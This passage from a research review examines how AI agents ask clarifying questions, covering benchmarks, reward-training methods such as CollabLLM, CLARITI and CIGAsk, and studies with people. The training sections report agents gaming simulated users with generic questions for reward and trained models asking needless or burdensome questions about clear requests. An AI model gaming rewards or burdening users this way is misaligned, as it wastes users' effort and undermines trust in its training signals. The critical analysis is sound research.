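More questions did not reliably bring larger gains. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 8.0 points from about one exchange per task, while Qwen3 gained 5.7 from about three. Asking can also make the research more expensive. The estimated cost of a report rose from $0.99 to $2.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by much less for most models.

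On a subset of 30 tasks, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro could ask clarifying questions at only one stage. Asking during planning helped both models most, even though planning allowed one exchange and the research stage allowed three. It gave Llama about 90% of the gain from asking at every stage, but gave Gemini less than half. A clarifying step at the start may therefore be nearly enough for one model but not for another.

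Feng and colleagues also had two people answer Gemini's questions on ten tasks. The average score rose from 71.3 without questions to 76.8 with the people's answers and 78.4 with the simulated user's. The gain from the people's answers was about three quarters as large, which is encouraging, though ten tasks are very few. The tasks also came from a benchmark, and someone with a real need might know better what they want or be less patient.

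### Ambiguity that a search brings to light

Suppose a user asks where the architect of a city's modern art museum studied. The request looks complete until the agent searches and finds that the city has two such museums.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark built from problems of this kind. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each require several searches and have a single correct answer. Each question also contains one to three points where the description fits several things, depends on an unstated version or standard of judgement, or includes a factual error. If the agent asks about such a point, a simulated user gives a clue that resolves it.

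The best of eleven models answered 43% of questions correctly when given no hint that a question might be ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41%, compared with 81% on versions without the ambiguity. When instructed to watch for ambiguity and ask if necessary, it reached 53%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Across the ten models with results in both settings, the same instructions raised average accuracy only from 29% to 34%. Agents became much better at noticing ambiguity, but noticing it did not always lead to a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with these instructions but got slightly fewer answers right.

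Some models asked good questions, but rarely. Qwen3.6-Max asked about one question per 14 tasks, and 90% of its questions got it past the obstacle. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions did so. Training to ask more often would help Qwen3.6-Max more than MiniMax-M2.7.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the ambiguity 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed straight away and 52% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues argue that the agents in the last group had often found several candidates, and so had reason to suspect an ambiguity, but kept searching for something only the user could tell them.

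As with Wen and colleagues' groups, the agents chose their own behaviour, and the points on which they searched repeatedly may have been harder. That could easily explain the gap between 57% and 52%, which was reversed for one model. It is less likely to explain the advantage of asking, which was at least 30 percentage points for all but one of the nine models compared. But in the benchmark a single clue is always enough, and a real user may not have that clue. For example, someone who has forgotten that the city has two museums may also have forgotten which one they meant.

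### People who steer the research

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, built a system called Deep Cognition that keeps consulting the user after research begins. It shows its reasoning and search terms, asks multiple-choice questions when it finds an ambiguity, and lets the user pause it and change its direction.

Thirteen graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes using Deep Cognition on a question of their own, then gave the same question to deep-research tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI. On a five-point scale, they rated Deep Cognition above Gemini, the strongest of the other tools, for transparency (5.0 against 4.0) and for how easily they could interrupt it (4.4 against 3.3). They rated the two tools' reports equally helpful, but gave Gemini's higher marks for coverage (4.5 against 4.0) and relevance (4.6 against 3.8).

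The relevance scores are surprising, because steering is supposed to keep a report on the subject the user cares about. Gemini may have been better at research. When the students compared Deep Cognition with a version of itself that ran without interaction, they rated the interactive reports 4.1 on average and the others 2.5. This comparison removes the difference between products, but the students had helped to write the reports they preferred. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the system's questions from the effect of the students' interruptions.

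A test with correct answers avoids the problem of self-assessment. On 22 difficult search questions, Deep Cognition got 9 right alone, 10 with help from four people with a middle-school level of knowledge, and 16 with help from four graduate-level participants. Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of knowledge and interaction. The size of the effect is very uncertain with such small groups, but the contrast suggests that interaction may help little when people use a research agent because they don't know the subject.

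### Whether automated judges know what users want

Most report scores in these tests come from language models or other automatic measures. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, checked such judgements against real users. Their tool, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from papers they select. It then proposes actions for a report, such as adding a section on a particular topic, and the researcher can edit or switch off each one before writing starts.

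The tool did well in tests with simulated users and automated judges. The team then interviewed 21 people while they used it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, proposed actions and reports, but their comments revealed nine kinds of error that the automated measures had missed. For example, some profiles overstated what the user knew, and some proposed actions drifted from the question.

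Balepur and colleagues then asked language models to predict the users' ratings. If users are satisfied 73% of the time, a judge that always predicts satisfaction is right 73% of the time, and none of the models beat this kind of constant guess. In UNDERSPEC-DR, IntentRL and IDRBench, judges mostly have the easier task of comparing a report with a written target. Large losses like those in UNDERSPEC-DR probably mean that real users would find the reports less useful, but users may not notice a gain of two or three points.

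## Training models to ask useful questions

Most models in these tests asked few questions unless instructed to, and the way developers train them may be part of the reason. In one common method, people read a conversation and rank several candidate replies. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more replies like the highest-ranked ones. People rank these replies without seeing what would follow, but a question helps only after the user has answered it.

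### Two replies, scored now and one turn later

Suppose ten people ask a model who won last night's football final. Six mean soccer and four mean American football. The model can name the soccer winner or ask which sport the person means.

Raters who score the replies immediately see a full answer in the first and none in the second, and a rater who was thinking of soccer will see nothing wrong with the first. But if the raters wait until the user has responded and the model has replied again, the first reply has satisfied six of the ten people and the second has satisfied all ten, though each of them had to send one short message.

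Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that rating single replies favours "complete but presumptuous answers". Their paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, introduced a method that scores a question by what happens after it. Simulated users answer each candidate question, the model gives its final answers, and responses are ranked by how many users get the answer they expected. A direct answer wins any tie, to discourage needless questions.

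In a test of three small models on 1,960 factual questions, those trained on these rankings scored 33–37 out of 100 for how well their answers matched the expected ones. Models trained with a conventional single-reply scorer scored 28–31, and models that always answered directly scored 21–25.

Some of the gain may come from hints that a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give. The simulated user knew the expected answer, and asking improved scores even on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

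The best models also asked a clarifying question every time. A version that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% of the questions, but its choices matched human labels of ambiguity only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model was right not to ask about some ambiguous questions because it could not have used the reply.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

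Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer tasks. For each candidate reply, their program simulates three continuations of up to two more turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averages this score:

task success − length penalty + interactivity

In a coding task, success means the program passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

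In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and deletes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B asks which word-splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge that rates only the reply's helpfulness gives A the higher score. Checking task success immediately gives both replies zero, because A's program is wrong and B doesn't contain one. Checking it after two more simulated turns gives B a much higher score than A, because the user's answers lead to a correct program.

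Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model in this way to edit documents, write code and solve maths problems. They report that it performed these tasks 18.5% better on average than the same model prompted to ask questions. That figure is relative, and the absolute gains are small. For example, maths accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, or from 25 to 33 of 200 problems. Interactivity rose by 46%, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded interactivity directly, and the judge's guidelines give the highest marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

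### CollabLLM's trial with people

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM.

The CollabLLM paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction over the original model. This is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a 17.6% higher average rating, because 56.9% of participants gave CollabLLM's document at least 9 out of 10 and 39.3% gave the original model's document at least 9, a gap of exactly 17.6 points. The share who gave at least 8 out of 10 differed by only 2.9 points (91.4% against 88.5%).

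People who used CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model, and 15.6% less than those whose assistant was instructed to ask questions. By these figures, the instructions alone made conversations about 6% longer. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". Another said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

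CollabLLM saved about three minutes in conversations that averaged 28. But every participant had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, even if they were happy with the original model's first draft. The trial therefore can't show whether answering questions is faster than accepting a good first attempt.

CollabLLM also asked more needless questions. On a benchmark of questions about passages of text, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If one in five questions were ambiguous, the trained model would make roughly 11 necessary requests for clarification and 22 needless ones per 100 questions.

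The simulated user may be partly responsible. It is instructed to make vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation, so the model was trained mostly on requests worth asking about.

### Learning what is worth asking about a bug

Simulating what happens after a coding agent asks questions takes a lot of computation, because it can take 30 steps to find out whether the questions led to a working fix. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided these simulations by first working out what makes a question useful. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions with those properties before a separate coding agent starts work.

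Researchers sorted the information missing from bug reports into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote real reports to leave out up to three of these categories, and an agent tried to resolve 700 of the rewritten reports. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the full reports.

They used Shapley values to estimate how much each category mattered. A category's Shapley value is the average difference it makes over every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither of two categories, 40% with error messages alone, 30% with expected behaviour alone, and 44% with both. Error messages add 20 points if they come first and 14 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 17. Expected behaviour adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value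 is 7.

In the real data, error information had the highest value, with 34% of the total weight in CLARITI's training, compared with 10.5% for expected behaviour. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the category most often missing is not the most important one, but their figures conflict. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of poor reports, but in their table that figure is for error information. If the table is right, the category most often missing is also the most important.

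To find out which questions users can answer, the researchers had two models write questions about 500 shortened reports, and GPT-5 checked whether the full reports contained the answers. Answerable questions tended to be about something specific, such as the Python version in use, whereas "What is the optimal version?" was unanswerable. The full report only roughly reflects what its author knows.

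CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether the model's questions are unanswered by the report, specific and non-repetitive, answerable by the user, and about important categories. If a set of questions fails an early check, it scores zero on the later ones. Otherwise, the model could score highly on answerability by asking for information it already had, such as the exit code of a build after reading that the build had failed with exit code 1.

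The table shows the percentage of 250 shortened reports for which the same coding agent produced a fix that passed all the tests.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions were about as useful as GPT-5's, leading to 92 fixes compared with 89, and CLARITI recovered three quarters of the loss with 41% fewer questions. However, only 37% of each model's questions were answerable. On average, CLARITI would ask a user three questions, only one of which they could usefully answer.

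When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerability, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. That may be partly why, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. Something else probably contributed, because 34% of GPT-5 Nano's questions were also answerable, and its questions led to fixes for 29.6% of the bugs.

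### Rewarding a question for the reply it gets

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that scores each question by how much the user's reply helps. In one example, involving a company's accounts for 2018 and 2019, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" (past losses that can reduce future tax) but doesn't give a year. The model asks, "Which period are you asking about?" and the simulated user answers that it means the end of 2019.

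A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, then calculates the probability of the correct answer, 73,260, with and without that reply. Within fixed limits, the question earns

0.3 × ln(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

If the reply raised the probability from 20% to 80%, the question would earn 0.42. In the same example, a model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeated the request. If that reply raised the probability from 20% to 22%, the question would earn 0.03.

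This reward can't teach a model to start asking, because a model that never asks gets no replies to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a separate reward for the decision to ask. When a request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking about it and loses 0.3 for answering straight away. When a request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering straight away. A third reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer.

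Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial documents. Instructions alone had worked badly. One prompt made the model ask about everything, and another made it ask about 41% of clear questions but only 33% of ambiguous ones. The table compares results with and without CIGAsk's two additional rewards, with answers scored from 0 to 1.

| Additional rewards | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
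|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Value of the reply only | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Decision to ask only | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The reward for deciding to ask had by far the larger effect on how often the model asked. But with about 16% of the benchmark's questions ambiguous, a model trained with the full method would ask about 14 necessary clarifying questions and 22 needless ones per 100 benchmark questions. This high rate of needless questions isn't inherent in the method, since a Gemma model that Li and colleagues trained with it asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. Its answer score was nearly as high, at 0.774.

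They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Reducing the reward for the decision to ask from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered the answer score to 0.702, below the 0.736 with no such reward. There is no obvious reason why a small reward would lead to a lower score than none, so chance probably played a part.

Deng and colleagues use a similar reward, but theirs measures how much the exchange raises the probability of the user's whole goal. Not asking earns zero, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. Across five agents doing customer-service tasks, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with the agents asking 1.2 questions per task.

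They also tried replacing this reward with a language model's rating of each question. One of the agents then succeeded on 8.0% of airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without questions and 17.3% with the original reward. There were only 50 airline tasks, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that a rating based only on the question can't show whether it will help.

### Making difficult questions expensive

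CollabLLM's penalty depends on the length of the conversation, but a short question can still be hard to answer. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user sort questions by how much effort they take to answer. A question is low-effort if the full version of the request already answers it. The agent's reward rises by 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. Each question that makes the user think and then reply "I don't know" lowers the reward by 0.1. Each question that would require extra work, such as reading code, lowers it by 0.5, so two of these would cancel out the reward for a perfect result. The reward also rises or falls depending on whether the agent follows the user's preferences, such as being asked questions only at the beginning.

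In one coding task, the agent had to find which parts of a program needed changing. After training, it asked questions about every vague request, up from half, but still seldom asked about precise ones. Without the penalties for effort, it asked more and more burdensome questions as training went on.

With the penalties, the agent did about as well on this task while demanding less of the simulated user. It scored 56.3 out of 100 with all the rewards and 56.8 when trained on task success alone.

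Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience use three agents on 100 bug reports. The participants gave the trained agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent resolved 71% of the problems, the model before training 70%, and GPT-5 85%. Since training barely changed the share of problems resolved, the improved score probably reflects how the agent interacted with people.

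The agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79% of cases. But some criticised excessive or generic questions, and the agent sometimes repeated itself when participants didn't have the details it needed. Participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix, so answering questions was easier for them than for most people who report bugs.

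### Learning the habits of a simulated user

High-effort questions stayed rare when a simulated user judged the effort, but Sun and colleagues found that human participants reported more of them from the trained agent than from the other two agents. They attribute this partly to the gap between simulated and real effort. Replacing the simulated user with one of four other language models had barely changed the agent's task scores, so testing with different simulated users is a poor substitute for a trial with people.

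A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues warn that a model can earn the reward with generic questions if the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any question. Their simulated user therefore gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. This prevents the model from relying on generic questions, but it would also teach the model not to ask "Can you tell me more?", which a real person might well answer with exactly the missing fact.

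Unreliable answers can also train a model to ask fewer questions. When Li and colleagues used a weaker model as the simulated user, its replies matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases they checked. In one mismatch, the user was supposed to want selling and administrative expenses but asked for research and development expenses instead. Good questions therefore received little or no reward, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Real users also misread questions and change their minds, so training on their replies could have a similar effect.

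### Rewards that need a correct answer

All these methods need something to compare the result with. Zhang and colleagues use known answers to factual questions. Li and colleagues use these too, but also need a label marking each request as ambiguous or clear. Deng and colleagues need a written statement of the user's goal, CLARITI needs the full bug report, and IntentRL needs a list of what the user wants.

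Wu and colleagues come closest to open-ended work with their document task, but they score a document by how closely its wording matches an existing article. The model would therefore lose points for writing a different article that the user would have preferred.

A fixed target also fails to account for users changing their goal because of what they learn from a question. Suppose someone asks for a shorter sign-up form, and the agent asks who is having trouble with the current one. The user finds that the complaints come from people who use screen readers, and decides to make the form accessible instead of shorter. The question was useful, but a reward based on the original goal would count it as a distraction. One participant in CollabLLM's trial praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". If those thoughts changed what the user wanted, none of these task-success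 measures would capture the benefit.

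## Experiments with people who answer clarifying questions

Experiments with people have measured some of the burden that clarifying questions place on users, which tests with simulated users can't measure. These experiments have mostly involved web search and short programming tasks.

### What a question costs the person who answers it

Suppose the agent working on the sign-up page asks, "Should people with expired invitations still be able to sign up?" The user is halfway through a budget. They need a minute to remember what the agent is doing, six minutes to find the company's policy, five seconds to type "no", and a few more minutes to get back into the budget. If they can't find the policy after six minutes, they either have no answer or give a guess that the agent will treat as fact. If the question arrives during a meeting, the agent may also sit idle for an hour.

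The burden of answering clarifying questions includes the time to answer, the effort to recall the context, the interruption of other work, the effort wasted on unanswerable questions, and the resulting frustration. Experiments usually record the time and ask people to rate their mental effort or frustration. They rarely measure interruption, because participants have set the time aside and have no other work to interrupt.

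### Good and poor questions in web search

Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, studied how the quality of a search engine's questions affects its users. Zou's doctoral thesis, *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (2021), gives the details. The 106 participants, mostly students and staff in science and computing, looked for relevant web pages on set topics and bookmarked them. Some saw only ordinary search results. Others also saw multiple-choice questions above the results, and clicking an answer started a new search based on it.

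One task was to find the scientific name of Idaho's state flower. A useful question was what the person wanted to know about the flower, with "scientific name" among the five possible answers. A related but useless question was identical except that it lacked that answer. An off-topic question was about the state flag. The table shows what happened on the results page that followed.

| Question the person answered | Relevant results bookmarked per page | Seconds spent on the page |
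|---|---|---|
| None (no questions shown) | 0.73 | 56 |
| Off-topic | 0.07 | 37 |
| Related but useless | 0.79 | 34 |
| Useful | 1.17 | 74 |

Answering an off-topic question harmed the search by sending it in the wrong direction. The published abstract also describes the related but useless questions as harmful, but in these figures they look closer to neutral, since people found about as many relevant results as without a question and spent less time on the page.

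Over a whole task, people who answered at least one useful question found 3.17 relevant results on average, compared with 2.40 for people who saw no questions. They were also more satisfied. They took 245 seconds, compared with 205 for the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the questions, because participants chose whether to answer. People who saw a useful question and ignored it found 2.57 relevant results, in 171 seconds. Those who answered may have done better partly because they worked harder at the task.

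Zou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Asking Clarifying Questions* by comparing people according to the questions they saw, whether or not they answered. Their 89 participants completed 241 searches. In a search for information about Bellevue, Washington, for example, a good question was which Bellevue the person meant, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

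| Questions shown | Relevant results found | Seconds | Found per minute | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 67 | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| One at every search, including a good one | 2.47 | 109 | 1.4 | 3.32 |
| Only good ones | 2.96 | 90 | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Only poor ones | 2.17 | 69 | 1.9 | 3.00 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a search engine should show good questions and hide the rest. The satisfaction ratings support this advice more strongly than the speed results do. People who saw only poor questions found more results per minute than people who saw none, which is hard to explain except by chance. No group that saw questions differed from the group without them by a statistically significant amount in results found or time taken.

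A poor question may also affect how people feel about later ones. Average satisfaction was 3.33 in sessions where a good question followed another good one, and 3.04 where it followed a poor one. Some sessions counted in both groups, so this is only a hint that a good question doesn't fully make up for an earlier poor one.

### From searches to long agent tasks

A search takes a minute or two, and a wrong turn wastes a few seconds. If a good question keeps a deep-research agent from spending half an hour researching the wrong Bellevue, it is far more useful than the same question in a search engine. Zou also found that people engaged most with questions when they expected a task to be difficult, which is encouraging for agents that take on difficult work.

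But a search engine's question is easy to ignore, since people can skip it and go straight to the results, as the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out. In the experiment with 89 people, participants clicked an answer about a quarter of the time when the question was poor and nearly two thirds of the time when it was good. If an agent waits for an answer, its user has to respond to every poor question, even if only to tell the agent to proceed.

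The experimenters also wrote the questions knowing what each participant was looking for, whereas an agent has to write its questions without that knowledge. A participant who clicked a misleading answer saw bad results within seconds and could search again, but someone who gives a research agent a misleading answer may not find out until the report arrives.

The finding most likely to carry over is that asking a bad question can be worse than asking none, because the harm comes from acting on the answer. The size of the benefits probably won't carry over, and they could be larger or smaller.

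People's willingness to answer may depend on how easy answering is. In a product search described in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product they were looking for, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. That is far more than the three questions CLARITI asked per bug report, but questions about a product take much less thought than questions about a bug.

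Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product description. With answers that unreliable, the question in the earlier sign-up example would save about 8 to 11 minutes instead of 12, not counting the time to answer it.

### Questions, examples and written instructions

People can express their preferences by answering questions, writing down what they want, or reacting to examples. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods in experiments with 388 participants. Each participant spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

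Some participants wrote a short paragraph. Others answered GPT-4's open questions or its yes-or-no questions, or judged examples that GPT-4 invented, such as a made-up article about yoga and mental health. When the topic was articles, two further groups judged real articles from a large collection. Participants then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. If it gave an 80% chance that someone would say "yes" and they did, it scored 0.8. Li and colleagues also calculated a score that was higher for methods that learned quickly.

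GPT-4's yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference on the bread question could have been due to chance. On the score that rewarded speed, GPT-4's three methods beat the paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons overall. Participants generally found the three methods no more mentally demanding than writing, and found yes-or-no questions and examples easier.

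The email task shows why a written instruction can fail. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" when they saw it. On average, participants' paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions for this task slightly worse than having no information about the person, though the difference may be noise. Only the invented examples improved its predictions by a statistically significant amount.

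If an agent had proposed "accept only addresses ending in .com or .co.uk" as a success criterion, that participant might well have approved it. Asking about a specific case, such as "Should I accept user@domain.edu?", would have exposed the mistake.

The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about how well current models ask questions. Its evidence about people should stay relevant longer, because people will still find it hard to state rules for cases they haven't seen. However, Li and colleagues measured how well a model predicted simple judgements, and nobody had to use or correct finished work.

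GPT-4 also simulated people with invented backgrounds. It imitated human participants well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread, so a simulated user that works for one kind of preference may fail for another.

### Programmers who answer design questions

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with a current coding agent and a task that had many acceptable results. It introduces Aporia, a tool that asks a programmer yes-or-no questions before an agent writes any code. For a website that manages papers submitted to a conference, it might ask, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The programmer can see reasons for each answer, view the relevant code, and add a comment. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one.

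Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, which mostly proposed plans and seldom asked questions. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the programmers had to decide who could see which details of a paper.

Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules they had put in place. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper itself.

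Nine participants said that Aporia raised issues they hadn't considered. Participants also made three times as many design decisions with Aporia, but this is less impressive because every answer to a question counted as a decision.

The extra questions did not clearly make the work feel harder. On a standard workload questionnaire, frustration averaged 1.79 with Aporia and 1.43 with Claude Code, while effort averaged 1.86 with Aporia and 2.14 with Claude Code. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 14 people the study could have missed a moderate one. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called questions "too detailed" or "too obvious".

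Aporia also made context easier to recall. Ten participants said the list of decisions helped them keep track, while five struggled to remember important parts of their conversations with Claude Code. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after learning from a link to the existing code that it already had one. Accepting it may have prevented a conflict, or may have turned an earlier programmer's arbitrary choice into a requirement.

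Aporia combines questions with a list and tests, so the experiment can't show how much the questions alone contributed. It also measured how well people understood their code, which is different from whether the code was what they wanted. The programmers had a fixed time for each task, so it's unclear whether answering questions would have saved them time.

### Open or multiple-choice questions

Aporia's designers first had people write their own answer to every question. After trials with early versions, they switched to yes-or-no questions with optional comments, which took less effort to answer. Li and colleagues also found that people considered yes-or-no questions easier than writing a paragraph. Neither result comes from a direct test of open against multiple-choice questions in a long agent task, and no such test appears to exist.

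People can also answer easy questions without thinking. One of Aporia's users admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The agent learns as little from an answer like that as from a habitual approval. Multiple-choice questions can also leave out the answer the user needs, as Zou's useless question about the Idaho flower did.

A closed question that accepts a free reply avoids some of these problems. GPT-4 asked one of Li and colleagues' participants whether to allow subdomains or special characters such as "+" and "_" in email addresses. The participant could have just said yes, but replied that subdomains and underscores were fine and plus signs were not. The question was easy to understand, and the answer covered three rules.

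### One list or several interruptions

Experiments with people provide even less evidence about when to ask. In early trials of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them waiting. The designers settled on showing five at a time. The programmers answered all the questions before the agent wrote any code, and three of them had difficulty changing direction later.

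In Zou's search experiment, people were most satisfied when they answered a question just before their last search (3.62 on average, compared with 3.27 just before their first). But people tend to stop searching once they've found what they need, so whatever they did last will look helpful, even if the timing of the question made no difference.

A fair test of when to ask questions would have an agent ask some users all its questions at the start and ask others the same questions one by one during the work. No published trial appears to have done this for a long task. The better timing may depend on what else the user is doing. Someone watching the agent work might prefer to answer questions as they arise, with the code in front of them, while someone about to leave for a meeting would want them all beforehand.

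### Measuring the whole job

There also appears to be no trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned people to answer an agent's questions before a long task and then measured total time, including rework. CollabLLM's trial with writers measured time but made everyone exchange at least eight turns with the assistant.

A trial of AI tools for programmers used a better method. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers listed the issues they planned to work on, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI for. The developers recorded how long they worked on each issue before and after submitting their code for review, and the two times were added to get the total time to finish it.

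Trials of clarifying questions need to measure total time, including corrections after review. Suppose a developer spends 6 minutes answering questions, 50 minutes working with the agent and 10 minutes making corrections after review, for a total of 66. Without questions, the same job takes 45 minutes before review and 40 after it, for a total of 85. The questions save 19 minutes overall, but a trial that measured time only up to the first submission would show them adding 11.

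Researchers could adapt this design by having the agent ask questions on a random half of the issues. The original trial counted only the time that developers actively spent on an issue, so researchers would also need to record how long the agent waits for answers and how long people take to return to the work its questions interrupted.

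## Experiments with people who review an agent's plan

Recent experiments have tested how well people notice what is wrong or missing in an agent's plan by letting them edit plans and asking them questions about plans with deliberate faults. Another experiment included a dangerous command among routine permission prompts.

### Six plans, three of them flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, booking flights and paying off a credit card. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

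About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. The others had to accept it as it was. In each group, some people checked every action as the agent carried out the plan, and the rest let the agent work alone.

Three of the six plans were perfect and three had a flaw. In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan puts both transactions in one step, but the agent takes only one action per step, so it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. The user has to split the step in two to fix this. The tutorial at the start explained the one-action rule.

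The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole task with all the necessary details, and 4 if a detail was missing or wrong. A score of 3 meant that at least one step would lead to the wrong kind of action. A score of 2 meant a fault in the format, like the one in the currency plan, and 1 meant that the plan left out part of the task.

The table gives a range where two groups of participants differed. The last column covers only people who let the agent carry out the plan on its own.

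| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | People who trusted the plan when they couldn't edit it | Plan quality, original → after editing | Correct results, original → after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in one step | 80–89% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10% |
| Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% |
| TV repair | A last step that the agent has no action for | 90–97% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% → 36% |
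| Alarms | None | 94–97% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% → 75% |
| Flights | None | 84–87% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% → 92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% → 3% |

### Trust that ignored the quality of the plan

For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues call the answer "calibrated" if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted a plan that scored less. Trusting the alarm plan therefore got a participant 1 point, and trusting the original currency plan got 0.

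The average score was 0.50, whether or not people could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 0.50, because three of the plans were perfect. The people who couldn't edit came close to doing that: averaged over the tasks, they trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the perfect ones.

This explains why calibrated trust was only 3% to 27% for the flawed plans, depending on the task and group. People said "yes" to nearly everything, which raised their scores for the perfect plans and lowered them for the flawed ones, so the high scores for the alarm plan don't show that anyone checked it. People in a pilot study had also rated the tasks with flawed plans as riskier, which gave participants some reason to read those plans more carefully.

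If 87% of people trust a flawed plan, 13% object to it, which is about the same as the careless reviewer's catch rate in the earlier approval calculation. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because they looked plausible, since each had a clear structure and covered most of the task. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Experience with language models had almost no correlation with calibrated trust in the plans (0.05), and people with more experience tended to trust the agent more.

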